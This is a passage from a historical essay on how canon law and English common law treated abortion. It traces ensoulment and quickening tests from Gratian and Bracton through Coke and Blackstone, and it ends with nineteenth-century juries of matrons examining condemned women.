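Church lawyers had drawn the same line before Aquinas was born by collecting older texts, a process traced in Huser's *The Crime of Abortion in Canon Law* (1942). Ivo, bishop of Chartres (died about 1116), included in one collection Augustine's comment on Exodus, Jerome's letter and the argument from the creation of Adam that readers wrongly credited to Augustine. He also included a letter in which Pope Stephen V assumed that anyone guilty of abortion was a murderer. In his *Decretum*, written in about 1140, Gratian made the distinction the test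 of homicide. Later commentators kept his test but variously called the fetus formed, "vivified" or "animated".

Courts and schools everywhere used the *Decretum*, but no pope had issued it as law. According to Huser, the distinction first entered an official collection of law for the whole Church in the *Decretals* of Pope Gregory IX, published in 1234. One ruling in that collection was a letter Pope Innocent III had sent in 1211 to the Carthusians, an order of monks. One of their monks had made a woman pregnant, and she miscarried, apparently after he handled her roughly in play. His superiors asked whether he could still serve as a priest. Innocent replied that he could if the fetus was not yet vivified, but that otherwise he must keep away from the altar.

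The issue was irregularity, a bar on receiving or exercising holy orders. A man incurred it by killing a human being, even without guilt. Aquinas notes that even a judge who justly sentences a criminal to death becomes irregular. The monk's sin with the woman and his carelessness were the same whether or not the fetus had a soul, so Innocent's answer depended only on whether a human being had died, which nobody could check.

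Another text in the same collection, known to lawyers by its opening words, *Si aliquis* ("if anyone"), made no such distinction. It treated as a murderer anyone who, out of lust or hatred, gave a man or woman something to prevent them from begetting, conceiving or bearing a child. Two earlier compilers, Regino of Prüm and Burchard of Worms, had included it, but Ivo left it out. Taken literally, it made a woman guilty of homicide for drinking a contraceptive potion, even though there was no fetus, formed or unformed.

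Raymond of Peñafort, the Spanish Dominican who compiled the *Decretals* for Gregory, had to reconcile the two texts. In a handbook for confessors that Huser dates to between 1223 and 1238, he decided that *Si aliquis* fixed the penance, but that a person had actually committed homicide, and so become irregular, only if the fetus had a soul.

| What the person did | Penance | Homicide? | Irregular, if a cleric? |
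|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented conception | As for murder | No | No |
| Caused an abortion before the soul arrived | As for murder | No | No |
| Caused an abortion after the soul arrived | As for murder | Yes | Yes |

Under Raymond's rule, the soul's arrival mattered much less than Gratian's words suggest. A laywoman who confessed to an abortion received the same penance whether it took place at three weeks or at six months. Irregularity did not concern her because she could not hold orders, so the distinction chiefly affected clerics. It could matter more outside the confessional. Accursius, the leading commentator on Roman law, treated the abortion of a formed fetus as homicide under the civil law too, and the English treatise known as Bracton borrowed from Raymond.

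### Applying a line that nobody could date

Church law on abortion set no date for the soul's arrival. Huser finds none in Gratian, the *Decretals* or Raymond. A church lawyer who needed a date had to take it from remarks on other subjects or from Roman law. Johannes Teutonicus, who wrote the standard gloss on Gratian, mentioned forty days for a male and eighty for a female while explaining a passage that did not concern abortion. Accursius, in his gloss on Roman law, set the date for abortion itself at forty days, without distinguishing by sex.

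Suppose the Carthusian's companion had miscarried fifty days after conceiving, in about the ninth week by the modern count. Under Accursius's figure, the monk had killed a human being. Under Johannes Teutonicus's figures, he had done so only if the child was a boy, and could return to serving at the altar if it was a girl. Applying either jurist's figures required knowing the date of conception. The monk might have remembered when he slept with her, but if they had slept together more than once, he could not tell which occasion led to the pregnancy, and a difference of a week or two could decide the case.

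The obvious alternative was to examine what the woman had lost. For anyone who accepted that shape shows a soul, a recognisable body would prove that the fetus had one. But miscarriages often took place in private, and confessors heard about them weeks or years later, when they had little to go on except the penitent's memory. Butler notes that English courts typically left women who used herbs to their confessors.

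Some scholars doubted that there was a single date to find. Roland of Cremona compared pregnancies to fig trees, which ripen their fruit sooner or later depending on how well they are fed. Nicole Oresme, a French philosopher writing in 1370, thought no one could determine when the soul enters. Few scholars shared these doubts, and Giles of Rome worked to reconcile the competing timetables.

Confessors needed a rule for doubtful cases, and Sylvester Prierias, a Dominican who died in the 1520s and wrote a widely used manual, supplied one. According to Haldane and Lee, he held that a penitent who did not know whether the abortion came before or after ensoulment should confess the graver sin and receive absolution for it, but do the penance for the lesser. Later canonists took a similar approach to another common doubt, allowing the full eighty days when nobody knew the sex of the fetus.

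Sylvester's rule works because the deed is already done. The priest can forgive the worst that may have happened while punishing only what is certain, and if he is wrong about the soul, nobody dies as a result. The rule does not help someone who has to decide before acting.

That situation arose when pregnancy threatened a woman's life. John Connery (1977), in *Abortion: The Development of the Roman Catholic Perspective*, reports that John of Naples, an early fourteenth-century theologian, introduced the case of a doctor who could save her by an abortion before the soul arrived. Antoninus, the archbishop of Florence, accepted it, as did several later writers of confessors' manuals, including Sylvester. Antoninus did not allow the same treatment once the fetus had a soul, even to save the mother. The same abortion could therefore be a doctor's duty one day and homicide the next, and he had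 to act without seeing the fetus. If he misjudged how far along the pregnancy was, he might let a woman die for the sake of a soul that had not yet arrived, or kill a child whom the same theologians considered a human being.

Some twelfth-century church lawyers refused a church funeral to a pregnant woman whose fetus was already alive when she died, unless the fetus was first removed, because an unbaptised child could not enter holy ground. Huguccio, a leading commentator on Gratian, answered that by this reasoning a pregnant woman could not attend mass. He would bury her in the churchyard with the child inside her, which meant nobody had to establish whether it had a soul.

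The clergy who faced irregularity had no such way out. In *Thesavrvs Casvvm Conscientiæ* (printed in 1627), a collection of cases, the English Benedictine Gregory Sayer still tied the penalty to an animated fetus, and so also had to discuss when a fetus becomes animated. In *Apologeticus Doctrinæ Moralis Eiusdem Societatis* (1672), the Jesuit Honoré Fabri devoted a separate question to the man who has procured an abortion and does not know whether the fetus had a soul.

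## The English rule from Bracton to Blackstone

English judges copied from Raymond of Peñafort's handbook for confessors when they wrote a general textbook of English law. The textbook, *On the Laws and Customs of England*, is known as Bracton, after Henry of Bratton (died about 1268), the last of three judges who worked on it over about forty years. Its chapter on homicide, which Harvard Law School Library's *Bracton Online* reproduces with notes on its sources, follows Raymond very closely. It keeps his division of homicide into spiritual and bodily kinds and his warning that a judge sins if he condemns a guilty man out of malice, though a royal court had little use for either.

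### Bracton's borrowed test

According to Bracton, a person who strikes a pregnant woman or gives her poison to cause an abortion commits homicide if the fetus is "already formed or quickened, especially if it is quickened" (Samuel Thorne's standard modern edition, vol. 2, p. 341).

"Quickened" is Thorne's translation of *animatum*, "ensouled", in the Latin text that a nineteenth-century Massachusetts court printed in *Commonwealth v. Parker*. The Massachusetts judges understood the word as Thorne later did, since they cited the passage to support a rule about women who were quick with child. But *Bracton* took its test from a canonist, for whom the question was whether the fetus had a soul. The Latin sentence doesn't mention movement or what the woman felt.

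*Pre-Natal Injury, Homicide And The Draft Criminal Code* (1986), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, infers from the "or" in Bracton's "formed or quickened" that Bracton counted the killing of a formed fetus as homicide even before quickening. That follows if "quickened" means felt movement. In the Latin, however, the distinction mostly disappears, because church lawyers took a formed fetus to be an ensouled one. Bracton may have been using both of the canonists' terms, though it is then hard to see why the treatise adds "especially" before the second. Travers Twiss, who translated the treatise in the nineteenth century, wrote "formed and animated", which turns the two alternatives into a single condition.

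The choice of translation affects the date. Butler (2022), in *Alito’s Leaked Draft Majority Opinion and the Medieval History of Abortion*, concludes that Bracton's rule covered only abortions after roughly the eighteenth or twentieth week. Butler (2005), in *Abortion by Assault*, placed the line in medieval common law at the end of the first trimester, about week 13. The earlier date suits Bracton's text better, since it is close to the longest of the traditional counts for the formation of the body. An abortion at 15 weeks would fall under the rule only if the earlier date is correct.

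*Fleta*, a law book of about 1290 that largely abridges Bracton, repeats the rule for a fetus that is formed and ensouled. It also extends the rule to a woman who destroys her own ensouled child with a potion, a case Bracton's sentence does not mention.

Neither book is a safe guide to what courts did. Butler warns that Bracton often fills gaps in English law with Roman law, or describes the law as its writers wished it to be. A rule copied from a confessor's handbook is clearly open to the same doubt.

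### A victim whom nobody had seen

*Britton*, a late thirteenth-century revision of Bracton, contains a rule that points the other way. A woman could not bring an "appeal", a private prosecution for felony, for an infant killed in her womb, because nobody had to answer an appeal that did not name the person killed. Butler takes this to mean that abortion was not homicide, but the rule barred only private prosecutions. A jury of local men could still accuse a suspect on the king's behalf.

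The *Mirror of Justices* denies that killing a child in the womb is murder, because nobody can judge whether it is a child before seeing it and knowing whether it is a "monster". This was a legal term for a newborn so malformed that, in Bracton, it did not count as a child for purposes of inheritance. Like the canonists, the *Mirror* treats human shape as important, but it holds that people can establish it only by looking. This does not explain why they could not look at a stillborn body afterwards, as the Greek version of Exodus had assumed they would. Historians treat the *Mirror* warily because some of the cases it reports are invented.

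In 1348 a man was accused of killing a child in its mother's womb. The judges thought he should not be arrested, because the indictment gave no baptismal name for the victim and because it was hard to know whether he had killed the child. Butler, following the legal historian Richard Ireland, stresses the missing name and the idea that the victim had never been *in rerum natura*, in the world of existing things. But the missing name was a weak reason, since juries regularly reported the killing of strangers whose names nobody knew, and the courts still treated those deaths as subject to the law.

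### Was the child alive, and did the blow kill it?

The argument about the difficulty of proof lasted longer. William Staunford, a judge who published a treatise on criminal law in 1557, held that a man who killed a child in the womb committed no felony. He wrote that the victim of a homicide had to be *in rerum natura*, and he repeated both reasons from 1348. He explained the second by saying that it is hard to tell whether the child died from the beating or from some other cause.

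Suppose a man beats a pregnant woman in May and she delivers a dead child in June. To send him to the gallows for the child's death, a jury would have to know that the child was alive when he struck her and that the blow killed it. Fetuses die in the womb for many reasons, and no one could examine this one until after delivery, when it was too late to learn much.

In Sims's case, in 1601, the judges said that beating a pregnant woman was not murder if her child was born dead, because it was unclear whether the child had been alive at the time of the beating or whether the beating had killed it. If the child was born alive with wounds on its body and then died of them, the attacker could be tried for murder, because a jury could now inspect the wounds.

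Edward Coke, who as attorney general had argued for that result, put it into his *Third Institute*, a treatise on criminal law printed in 1644, ten years after he died. Under his rule, if a woman who is quick with child kills it in the womb by a potion or otherwise, or if a man beats her so that the child dies inside her, the offence is "a great misprision, and no murder". A misprision was a serious offence below felony, so it did not carry the death penalty. If the child is born alive and then dies of the potion or the beating, the offence is murder.

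Much of this follows from the two problems of proof. A live birth shows that the child survived the blow, and marks on its body help show what killed it. After a stillbirth, the mother's evidence that she had felt the child move until the day of the attack would help show that it had been alive. This is consistent with Coke's requirement that she be quick with child, though he did not give it as his reason.

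The fit is imperfect, because convicting a man of Coke's misprision also required a jury to find that he had caused the child's death. If nobody could know that, the right verdict was acquittal, not conviction for a lesser offence. Judges may have accepted weaker proof when the penalty was not death, though none of these writers said so.

Coke also had a reason unrelated to evidence. He wrote that in law a child is "accounted a reasonable creature" in the world of existing things when it is born alive. The phrase recalls the rational soul, but Coke tied it to birth, which witnesses could see. The word "accounted" suggests that he was defining a legal status and leaving questions about the soul to others.

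Matthew Hale, a chief justice who died in 1676, wrote that killing the child of a woman "quick or great with child" was a great crime but neither murder nor manslaughter. In his *History of the Pleas of the Crown*, printed in 1736, he gave two separate reasons, as Staunford had: the child was not yet *in rerum natura*, and nobody could legally know whether the act had killed it.

But Hale did not accept Coke's rule about a live birth. He relied on a case of 1327, in which a man had beaten a woman carrying twins. One died in the womb. The other was born, received baptism, and died two days later from the injury. The judges were unwilling to call even the second death a felony. If proof had been the only obstacle, that death should have qualified, because the child had been named and seen alive, and the report gave the cause of death. Hale must have thought that a victim of homicide had to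 be in existence when the blow fell.

Later writers mostly sided with Coke. William Hawkins, in his 1716 treatise on criminal law, thought it clearly murder if the child was born alive and then died, "notwithstanding some opinions to the contrary", and Blackstone agreed.

### From "ensouled" to "able to stir"

By Coke's time the test had changed, though no court or writer had announced it. Bracton had asked whether the fetus was formed or ensouled, but Coke asked whether the woman was quick with child, without mentioning the fetus's shape.

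The word "quick" made it easy for English lawyers to shift the test from ensoulment to felt movement. It is an old word for "living", as in "the quick and the dead", so it was a natural translation of *animatum* ("ensouled"). A child that moves is plainly alive, and the same word came to describe its first felt movement. Human shape dropped out of the test, since nobody could check it in the womb, whereas any woman could testify to what she had felt. English courts also had long practice in asking whether a condemned woman was quick with child.

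The treatises were loose about when protection began. Hale's "quick or great with child" and Hawkins's "big with child" suggest that both men meant a woman far along in pregnancy and did not much care about the exact day. Blackstone came closest to a definition when he wrote of an infant "able to stir". None of them wrote that the woman had to have felt it move, which became the test because it was the evidence courts could get.

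| Text | Offence | Grade | Stage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracton (before 1268) | Causing an abortion by a blow or poison | Homicide | Formed or ensouled |
| *Fleta* (about 1290) | The same, and a potion the woman takes herself | Homicide | Formed and ensouled |
| *Britton* (late 1200s) | Killing an infant in the womb | The mother may not bring an appeal | None stated |
| *Mirror of Justices* (1290s) | Killing an infant in the womb | Not murder | None before birth |
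| Staunford (1557) | Killing a child in the womb | No felony | None before birth |
| Coke (1644) | Killing it by a potion, a blow or otherwise | Great misprision; murder if born alive and then dies | Quick with child |
| Hale (printed 1736) | Killing it by a potion or a blow | "Great crime", but never homicide | Quick or great with child |
| Blackstone (1765–69) | Killing it by a potion, a blow or otherwise | Serious misdemeanour; murder if born alive and then dies | Quick with child, "able to stir" |

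The fall from homicide to a lesser offence was less steady than the first and last rows suggest. Staunford did not treat killing a fetus as a felony, but Coke later called it a serious offence. Blackstone nevertheless presented the change as one step. He wrote that the ancient law had called the act homicide or manslaughter, and that the law of his own day took a milder view. He cited Bracton for the ancient law, and so assumed that Bracton's ensouled fetus was the same as his own stirring infant.

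### Whom the king's courts tried

In twenty years of archival research, Butler has found roughly 88 cases of abortion by assault from the thirteenth to the fifteenth centuries, but none in which the king's courts tried a woman for ending her own pregnancy with drugs or instruments. The few such cases that survive come from church records.

One of the assault cases came before royal judges in London in 1244. Sarah, the wife of Aubyn le Portour, brought an appeal against a woman named Maud and her daughter Stanota. She said they had beaten her on 4 June 1238, causing her to give birth prematurely to a boy on 29 August. The two women denied touching her and argued that she had no ground for an appeal if she had borne a living child fifteen weeks after the supposed beating and the child had been baptised and lived three days. The dates in the printed record are about twelve weeks apart. The mayor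 and citizens found that there had been no beating and no premature birth, and the court took Sarah into custody for a false accusation.

The defendants clearly thought that the live birth helped them, although under Coke's rule it would have exposed them to a charge of murder. Their point about causation was also reasonable, because a jury would have had trouble connecting a beating with a birth twelve weeks later, even if it accepted that both had happened.

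A Yorkshire case from the end of the period is harder to interpret. According to *Criminal chaplains in Yorkist Yorkshire* (2024), local jurors accused a chaplain, William Turnour, of beating a pregnant woman, Cecilia Wright, to death in September 1482. A second chaplain carried off her child to an unknown place. The jurors called her death a felony and a murder, but used neither word about the child and did not say whether it had been born alive. Perhaps they thought its death was not a separate felony, or perhaps they did not know what had happened to it. Turnour escaped trial through a general pardon from Richard III.

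The medievalists Karl Shoemaker, Mireille Pardon and Sara McDougall argue in *Abortion was a crime?* (Law and History Review) that quickening decided whether an assault of this kind was a homicide, and so a felony. The London and Yorkshire records contain no sign of anyone applying that test, and no mention of whether the fetus was formed, had a soul or had moved. Two records prove little about the other 86 or so, but they are a reason to doubt that jurors thought in Bracton's categories.

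Jurors rarely convicted men accused of killing an unborn child by assaulting a pregnant woman. Some historians have concluded that Englishmen did not believe such an assault was homicide, or were unwilling to hang a man for a crime against a woman. Butler disagrees. She thinks people did regard these assaults as felonies, and cites the husbands who took part as plaintiffs. Low conviction rates cannot settle the matter, because they would also result from the difficulty of proving that a blow had killed an unseen child. Butler also notes that the law held men responsible even when they seem not to have known that the woman was pregnant, and jurors may well have been reluctant to convict in those cases.

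None of this evidence says much about women who took herbs in private, whom the courts usually left to their confessors.

### The dispute over abortion before quickening

Coke, Hale and Blackstone all stated how serious an offence it was to kill a quick child, but none set a penalty for abortion before quickening. Historians and lawyers have drawn three different conclusions from this omission: early abortion was lawful, it was unlawful but the courts would not punish it on its own, or it was a crime all along.

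The argument is heated in large part because it bears on American constitutional law. Cyril Means developed the case for lawfulness in the late 1960s, while he was general counsel of NARAL, an organisation campaigning to repeal abortion laws. Justice Harry Blackmun cited him seven times in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. On the other side, Finnis and George (2022) use common-law history to argue that the American constitution protects the unborn as persons. The Supreme Court also drew on common-law history when it overruled *Roe* in 2022.

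According to a student essay published by GW Law, Means held that Englishwomen had a common-law liberty to abortion at every stage of pregnancy, not only before quickening, from 1327, the date of the case of the twins, to 1803. Coke's treatment of abortion as a misprision conflicts with this claim. Means attributed it to a personal animus that led Coke to revive Bracton's view against later authority.

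Means's reading is weak for abortion after quickening. His best evidence is the two fourteenth-century cases and Staunford's treatise, which deny that killing a child in the womb was a felony but do not show that women were free to do it. In both cases the accused was a man, and the 1327 case concerned violence against a pregnant woman, which nobody could claim a right to commit. The judges of 1348 objected that the indictment named no victim and that the death was hard to prove. Those were reasons not to convict a man of a capital felony, but the act could still have been a lesser offence. Hale knew the same cases and still called it a great crime.

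He has more support for the earlier months. Every writer from Coke onwards applied the offence to a woman who was quick, great or big with child. Those words would have been pointless if an earlier abortion had been the same offence.

The middle reading rests on a rule about the woman's death. Hale wrote that a person who gave a woman a potion to cause an abortion was guilty of murder if it killed her, because he had given it "unlawfully to destroy her child within her". Blackstone had a similar rule for anyone who gave "a woman with child" a medicine to procure abortion. Neither required that she be quick. If the act was unlawful at any stage of pregnancy, a person could go unpunished for the abortion itself and still be held responsible if the woman died. In roughly the same way, a person who shoots at someone else's deer without permission may face only a small penalty if he hits nothing,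 but a grave one if he kills a gamekeeper.

The GW Law essay objects that both passages concern someone who gives a dangerous drug to another person, and that neither treats this as murder unless the woman dies. The rule therefore does not show that a woman who took a herb herself did anything unlawful. But the objection does not explain why Hale used the word "unlawfully". He said the wrong lay in the purpose of destroying the child, when he could have pointed to the danger to the mother.

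Joseph Dellapenna, a law professor, defends the third reading in the revised edition of *Dispelling the Myths of Abortion History* (2022). He argues that royal courts dealt with abortions caused by injury, while church courts dealt with those caused by potions until the royal courts took over that jurisdiction. On this account, potions are scarce in the king's records because church courts heard those cases. A medieval woman who took an abortifacient might therefore have committed no felony but still have faced penance. Shoemaker and his colleagues similarly point out that the Latin *crimen* was closer to "sin", while English lawyers used "felony" for what people now call a crime.

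*Recycling the Myths of Abortion History*, Dellapenna's First Things essay replying to his critics, cites his strongest medieval case, *Rex v. Code* (1281). The record describes the dead child as of one month's gestation. If that is accurate, someone was charged over a fetus far too young to have quickened. It was also too young to meet Bracton's test, since a month is less than even the forty days that canonists allowed for a male. The case would then show jurors ignoring both tests. But it is hard to see how anyone in 1281 could have known that a woman was a month pregnant, or even that she was pregnant. The jurors may have been repeating the woman's guess, and an accusation does not establish what a judge would have held.

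The best later case is that of Eleanor Beare, whom a court at Derby convicted in 1732 of destroying the fetus in the womb of Grace Belfort. The charge does not mention quickening, and her sentence included the pillory and three years in prison. The only account comes from a magazine, and historians have searched for the official record without finding it. Because Belfort testified that the two had been drinking heavily, the GW Law essay suggests that the court may have regarded the abortion as nonconsensual. A 1602 indictment over a swallowed abortifacient also has a weakness as evidence, because the fetus may already have quickened.

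Carla Spivack, another law professor, attacked Dellapenna's use of such cases in *To "Bring Down the Flowers"*. She argues that most were claims for compensation by pregnant women against people who had assaulted them, and so are not evidence that abortion itself was illegal. She finds that when abortion did trouble the authorities, it was because it could conceal extramarital sex. In one of her examples, a woman died while trying to end her own pregnancy, and the verdict condemned her for suicide but did not address the attempted abortion. Butler's archival work supports Spivack's main point, since it found assaults in the king's courts but no self-induced abortions. However, Butler holds that people regarded the assaults as felonies, which fits less well with Spivack's description of these cases as private claims.

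Dellapenna answers that Spivack often assumes a woman was unmarried when the record does not give her marital status, and that the woman in Sims's case certainly had a husband. He also points out that clerks usually recorded what died as a "child". This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it shows only how clerks described the loss, and the killer seldom appears as a murderer in the same records.

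The two also disagree about why there were so few prosecutions. Spivack takes this as evidence of legal indifference to early abortion. Dellapenna thinks there was little to prosecute, because the potions either failed or were likely to kill the woman, and he points to the many trials for killing newborns as a contrast. But a miscarriage in the second month, unlike the killing of a newborn, usually leaves no body for a jury to examine. We would expect few prosecutions whether early abortion was lawful, rare, or a crime that nobody could prove.

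"Bringing down the flowers" meant bringing on a woman's period, and herbals contained many recipes for it. If a woman whose period was late took the herbs and bled, no one could prove in court that she had been pregnant. Before the Reformation, many attempts at abortion led to charges of witchcraft. Dellapenna thinks this was because witnesses could testify to a spell even when prosecutors could not prove a pregnancy.

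## Juries of matrons: testing for quickening in court

English judges had one regular occasion to find out whether a living woman was pregnant. A woman under sentence of death could "plead her belly" by telling the judge she was pregnant. He then ordered twelve women, known as a jury of matrons, to examine her. If they found her quick with child, he postponed the execution until she had given birth, but the law let the hanging go ahead if they found her pregnant and not yet quick.

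These verdicts are evidence of how reliable quickening was as a sign of pregnancy, because the matrons had to answer yes or no and, if the prisoner lived, the next few months showed whether she had been pregnant.

### The plea and the examination

The prisoner made her plea only after her conviction, so nobody could prepare for it, and the sheriff picked the matrons from the women already in the courtroom. By the early nineteenth century, courts locked the doors first so that nobody could escape (Crosby, 2019, *Abolishing Juries of Matrons*). According to *A Jury of Matrons* (Forbes, 1988), a study of English cases from the thirteenth century onwards, the women swore to determine whether the prisoner was quick with child, and a bailiff swore to keep them without food, drink or fire until they had decided. They took her into a private room and came back with a verdict. They generally only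 examined her belly and felt her breasts (Clifford, 2016, *Pregnant and condemned*).

If the jury found the woman "quick", the judge postponed her execution from one session of the court to the next, until she gave birth or enough time had passed to prove that she was not pregnant. In principle she was then hanged. But Clifford finds that in the early nineteenth century women who pleaded pregnancy were generally pardoned or transported to a penal colony instead.

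A condemned woman had every reason to lie about feeling movement, so her word was worth little. The matrons had to find a sign themselves, such as a kick or a swollen belly. A hand on the belly usually detects movement later in pregnancy than the woman does, and a fetus can lie still for half an hour, so the matrons were likely to miss some women who had felt their child move.

Before quickening became the test, pregnancy alone could delay punishment. A legal text attributed to William the Conqueror grants this delay to any condemned woman who is pregnant. Butler (2019) argues in *More than Mothers* that medieval matrons had training in obstetrics, and that until at least 1348 they had to decide whether a convict had conceived, which is harder to detect than movement. The change to quickening may have been gradual, because in a court record of 1383 that Butler quotes, twelve matrons swear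 only that a convict named Agnes was pregnant.

By the eighteenth century, being "barely with child" clearly did not qualify a woman for a reprieve. Blackstone added that a woman could have only one reprieve, so that she could not escape by becoming pregnant again in prison. Hale, writing earlier, would have allowed a second if the child quickened after the matrons had given their verdict. In 1845 the commissioners drafting a criminal code objected that the one-reprieve rule contradicted the purpose of the plea, "tenderness towards the innocent infant". The same objection applies to the requirement of quickening, since a fetus is just as innocent before quickening as after it.

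### The inheritance writ

Courts also used matrons in inheritance disputes, where it did not matter whether the child had quickened. If a man died and his widow claimed to be carrying his child, the relative who stood to inherit could ask for a writ *de ventre inspiciendo*, an order to inspect her belly. The matrons had to report whether she was pregnant and, in many cases, when she would give birth.

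In 1220 Peter Constable complained that his brother's widow, Muriel, was inventing a pregnancy to keep him from the estate. Fourteen London matrons examined her and reported that she was with child. At Peter's request the court kept her in custody, partly to stop her from smuggling in another woman's baby. Forty-eight weeks after she last saw her husband, she had still not given birth, and she admitted that she was not pregnant. This is the clearest case in Forbes's study of matrons reporting a pregnancy that did not exist. In 1596 matrons judged that Dorothy Willoughby was twenty weeks pregnant, and she later gave birth to a daughter.

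Felt movement could still come up as evidence. In 1222 a widow named Agnes told the court that she had rejoiced to feel her child move. Her son-in-law, whose wife would lose the estate if the child was a boy, disputed the pregnancy. The judges held Agnes in a castle in Oxford and waited, so they did not have to decide whom to believe.

### Five prisoners

Five of the criminal cases Forbes describes show how the examination worked in the nineteenth century. The outcomes for Wright and Wycherley come from Clifford.

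| Prisoner | Who examined her | What they found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Wright, Norwich, 1832 | Twelve matrons, then three medical men the next morning | Matrons: not quick. Medical men: quick, in about the fifth month | She won a reprieve, had a healthy daughter on 11 July, and died before her transportation |
| Anne Wycherley, 1838 | Twelve matrons and a surgeon | Matrons: not quick. Surgeon: not pregnant, or only very early | The judge delayed the execution to make sure; she died on the gallows at Stafford on 5 May |
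| Mary Ann Hunt, 1847 | Twelve matrons, who declined a surgeon's help; later, doctors sent by the government | Matrons: not quick. Doctors: pregnant, and past the usual time of quickening | She had a healthy son three months later; her sentence became transportation for life |
| Christiana Edmunds, 1872 | Twelve matrons with a doctor | Not quick | The government spared her on grounds of insanity |
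| Catherine Webster, 1879 | The prison matron, a surgeon and twelve matrons | Not quick; the surgeon could not tell whether she was pregnant | She died on the gallows on 29 July |

The matrons' clearest error was in Wright's case. Her trial was on 22 March (probably in 1833, since Forbes says it was a Friday). If her daughter was born at full term, Wright was about 24 weeks pregnant when the matrons examined her. Nearly all the women in the Greek study by Tsakiridis and colleagues had felt movement by then, so quickening had almost certainly happened and the matrons failed to detect it.

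The matrons in Hunt's case may have answered the legal question correctly. Forbes describes her baby as a "seven months' son", born three months after the verdict. If that is right, she was only about four months pregnant in court and may not have felt the baby move yet, and the fault would lie with the rule. But she was probably further along, since the doctors who examined her thought so and a healthy baby born at seven months would have been unusual in 1847. The judge also asked the matrons whether they meant that she had no living child inside her, and they were certainly wrong to say yes.

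The verdicts on Wycherley and Edmunds were probably right. Wycherley was executed some seven weeks after her trial, by which time a pregnancy should have been easier to recognise. Edmunds had spent five months in prison before her trial, so a child conceived before then would have been large enough to notice.

Nobody knows whether the court made a mistake about Webster. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, the prison matron had examined her four days earlier and did not believe her. The surgeon swore that she was not quick and had not reached the fourth month, but he could not say whether she was pregnant. The judge confirmed that only a quick child could stay the execution. There was an inquest after her death but no autopsy. If she was ten weeks pregnant, the fetus died with her even though everyone in court applied the rule correctly.

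### What did "quick with child" mean?

The matrons in Wycherley's case had sworn to find whether she was "quick with child". After hearing the surgeon, the judge explained that a woman is "quick with child" once she has conceived, and "with quick child" once the child has quickened. His definition is puzzling because Blackstone had used "quick with child" for a woman who was more than merely pregnant. Under the judge's definition, any pregnancy should have saved Wycherley.

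He may have meant exactly that, since he delayed the execution to find out whether she was with child and did not mention quickening as a condition. But he may simply have been cautious about hanging a woman when the evidence was uncertain. His definition did not settle English practice. According to an official report of 1867, the matrons swore to determine whether the prisoner was "with child of a quick child", which by his definition required quickening. At Webster's trial in 1879, the judge used the two phrases as if they meant the same thing.

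In Calcutta in 1777, sixty years before Wycherley's trial, the judge John Hyde had also read the oath generously, but he gave the wider meaning to the opposite phrase, "with quick child". His notebooks, transcribed by NJIT, an American university, record that a convict named Peggy pleaded that she was two months pregnant. Hyde took the phrase to mean with a living child, so he thought matrons who were satisfied that a woman was pregnant should find in her favour unless they were convinced that the child was dead. He admitted that many law books disagreed. The jury found that Peggy was not pregnant, so his reading did not affect her case.

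Hyde would have treated every fetus as alive until somebody had reason to think otherwise, whereas Blackstone's rule treated it as not yet alive, or at least not yet protected, until somebody detected movement. An Irish judge did much the same as Hyde in 1841, when he told a jury of matrons that if they found the prisoner pregnant, "that will do". A Scottish court had asked midwives only about pregnancy as early as 1765.

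### The doctors' attack

In discussing Mary Wright's case, the *London Medical Gazette* complained that the law left such decisions to "female stragglers and idlers" who happened to be in court. It also attacked the quickness requirement for giving no protection in the earlier months. In August 1843 the British Medical Association unanimously condemned the requirement for "making a distinction where there is no difference".

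Some lawyers knew of this objection. A note reprinted under *R v Thursfield* in the English Reports, which seems to belong to the report of Wycherley's case, quotes a medical writer who held that the child's life is the same at every period of pregnancy. He also shared Medicus's mistaken theory of what causes the sensation, but his claim about the child's life does not depend on that theory.

The force of the objection depends on why a judge asked about quickening. If he took movement as evidence that the child had come to life, the doctors had an excellent answer. The judge in Hunt's case seems to have thought this way, since he took "not quick" to mean that there was no living child. The *Medical Times and Gazette* argued in 1872 that the rule had survived from a time when doctors also believed that the child was not alive before quickening, and added that doctors now listened for the fetal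 heart instead.

If the judge wanted quickening only as reliable proof, the doctors' point about life did not answer his reason. A court that accepted any claim of early pregnancy would have had to delay the execution of almost every woman who made one. But a court could wait, as the judge in Wycherley's case did. The prisoner was already in a cell, and a few more weeks would usually have exposed a false claim, as they had with Muriel in 1220.

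The *Gazette* made a sharper complaint by comparing the two uses of matrons. In property law, an embryo could inherit an estate from the moment of conception. Under criminal law, a court could put the same embryo to death three or four months later for its mother's crime. The editor asked how anyone could explain this if the fetus had no life until it quickened.

A lawyer could answer that the two rules do not strictly conflict, because property law does not have to suppose that an embryo is alive. The court can hold the estate open for a child who may be born later, and if no child is born, the next heir takes it. But this answer supports the *Gazette*, since it is hard to see why a judge who would wait nine months to protect a possible child's claim to land would not also wait to save its life.

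### How often were the matrons wrong?

The medical journals' attacks on matrons as ignorant were also a claim to the matrons' place in court. Male doctors were taking over deliveries from midwives, and Crosby points out that the medical profession was reorganising itself at this time as a body open only to men.

Crosby argues that the attack did not match what courts were doing. A surgeon had joined a jury of matrons at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, in 1809, and by the 1830s matrons could ask for medical help during an examination. Doctors did not always do much better. James Blundell, a professor of obstetrics at Guy's Hospital in London, wrote in 1834 that the surest way to tell whether a woman was pregnant was to wait nine months. Still, the criticism was fair in Hunt's case, because the court offered the matrons a surgeon and they turned him down.

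The surviving cases are also a poor guide to how often matrons erred. Many of the cases in Forbes's study come from medical journals, which had little reason to report a correct verdict. Writers then retold the same failures for decades. A newspaper article in Papers Past about the Edmunds case repeats the telescope story and then retells a mistaken verdict of 1832, evidently Wright's.

Crosby's list of later juries, by contrast, contains sixteen verdicts between 1879 and 1931, and in thirteen of them the matrons found the prisoner quick. None of those thirteen women was hanged. Newspapers or court records mention medical evidence in at least ten of the sixteen cases. But this list is skewed in the opposite direction, because it draws partly on a Home Office table of women respited for pregnancy, which left out those whose pleas had failed. Crosby found all three negative verdicts elsewhere.

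Some errors could never have come to light. Doctors exposed the mistakes about Wright and Hunt because they reached the women before they were hanged. If a pregnant woman was executed as scheduled, there was no birth to prove the jury wrong. A mistaken finding of pregnancy could also go unnoticed if the prisoner was pardoned before her supposed due date. An error rate therefore can't be calculated from this record, but it does show that matrons could miss a pregnancy of nearly six months, when quickening should have been easy to establish.

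### Parliament makes pregnancy the test

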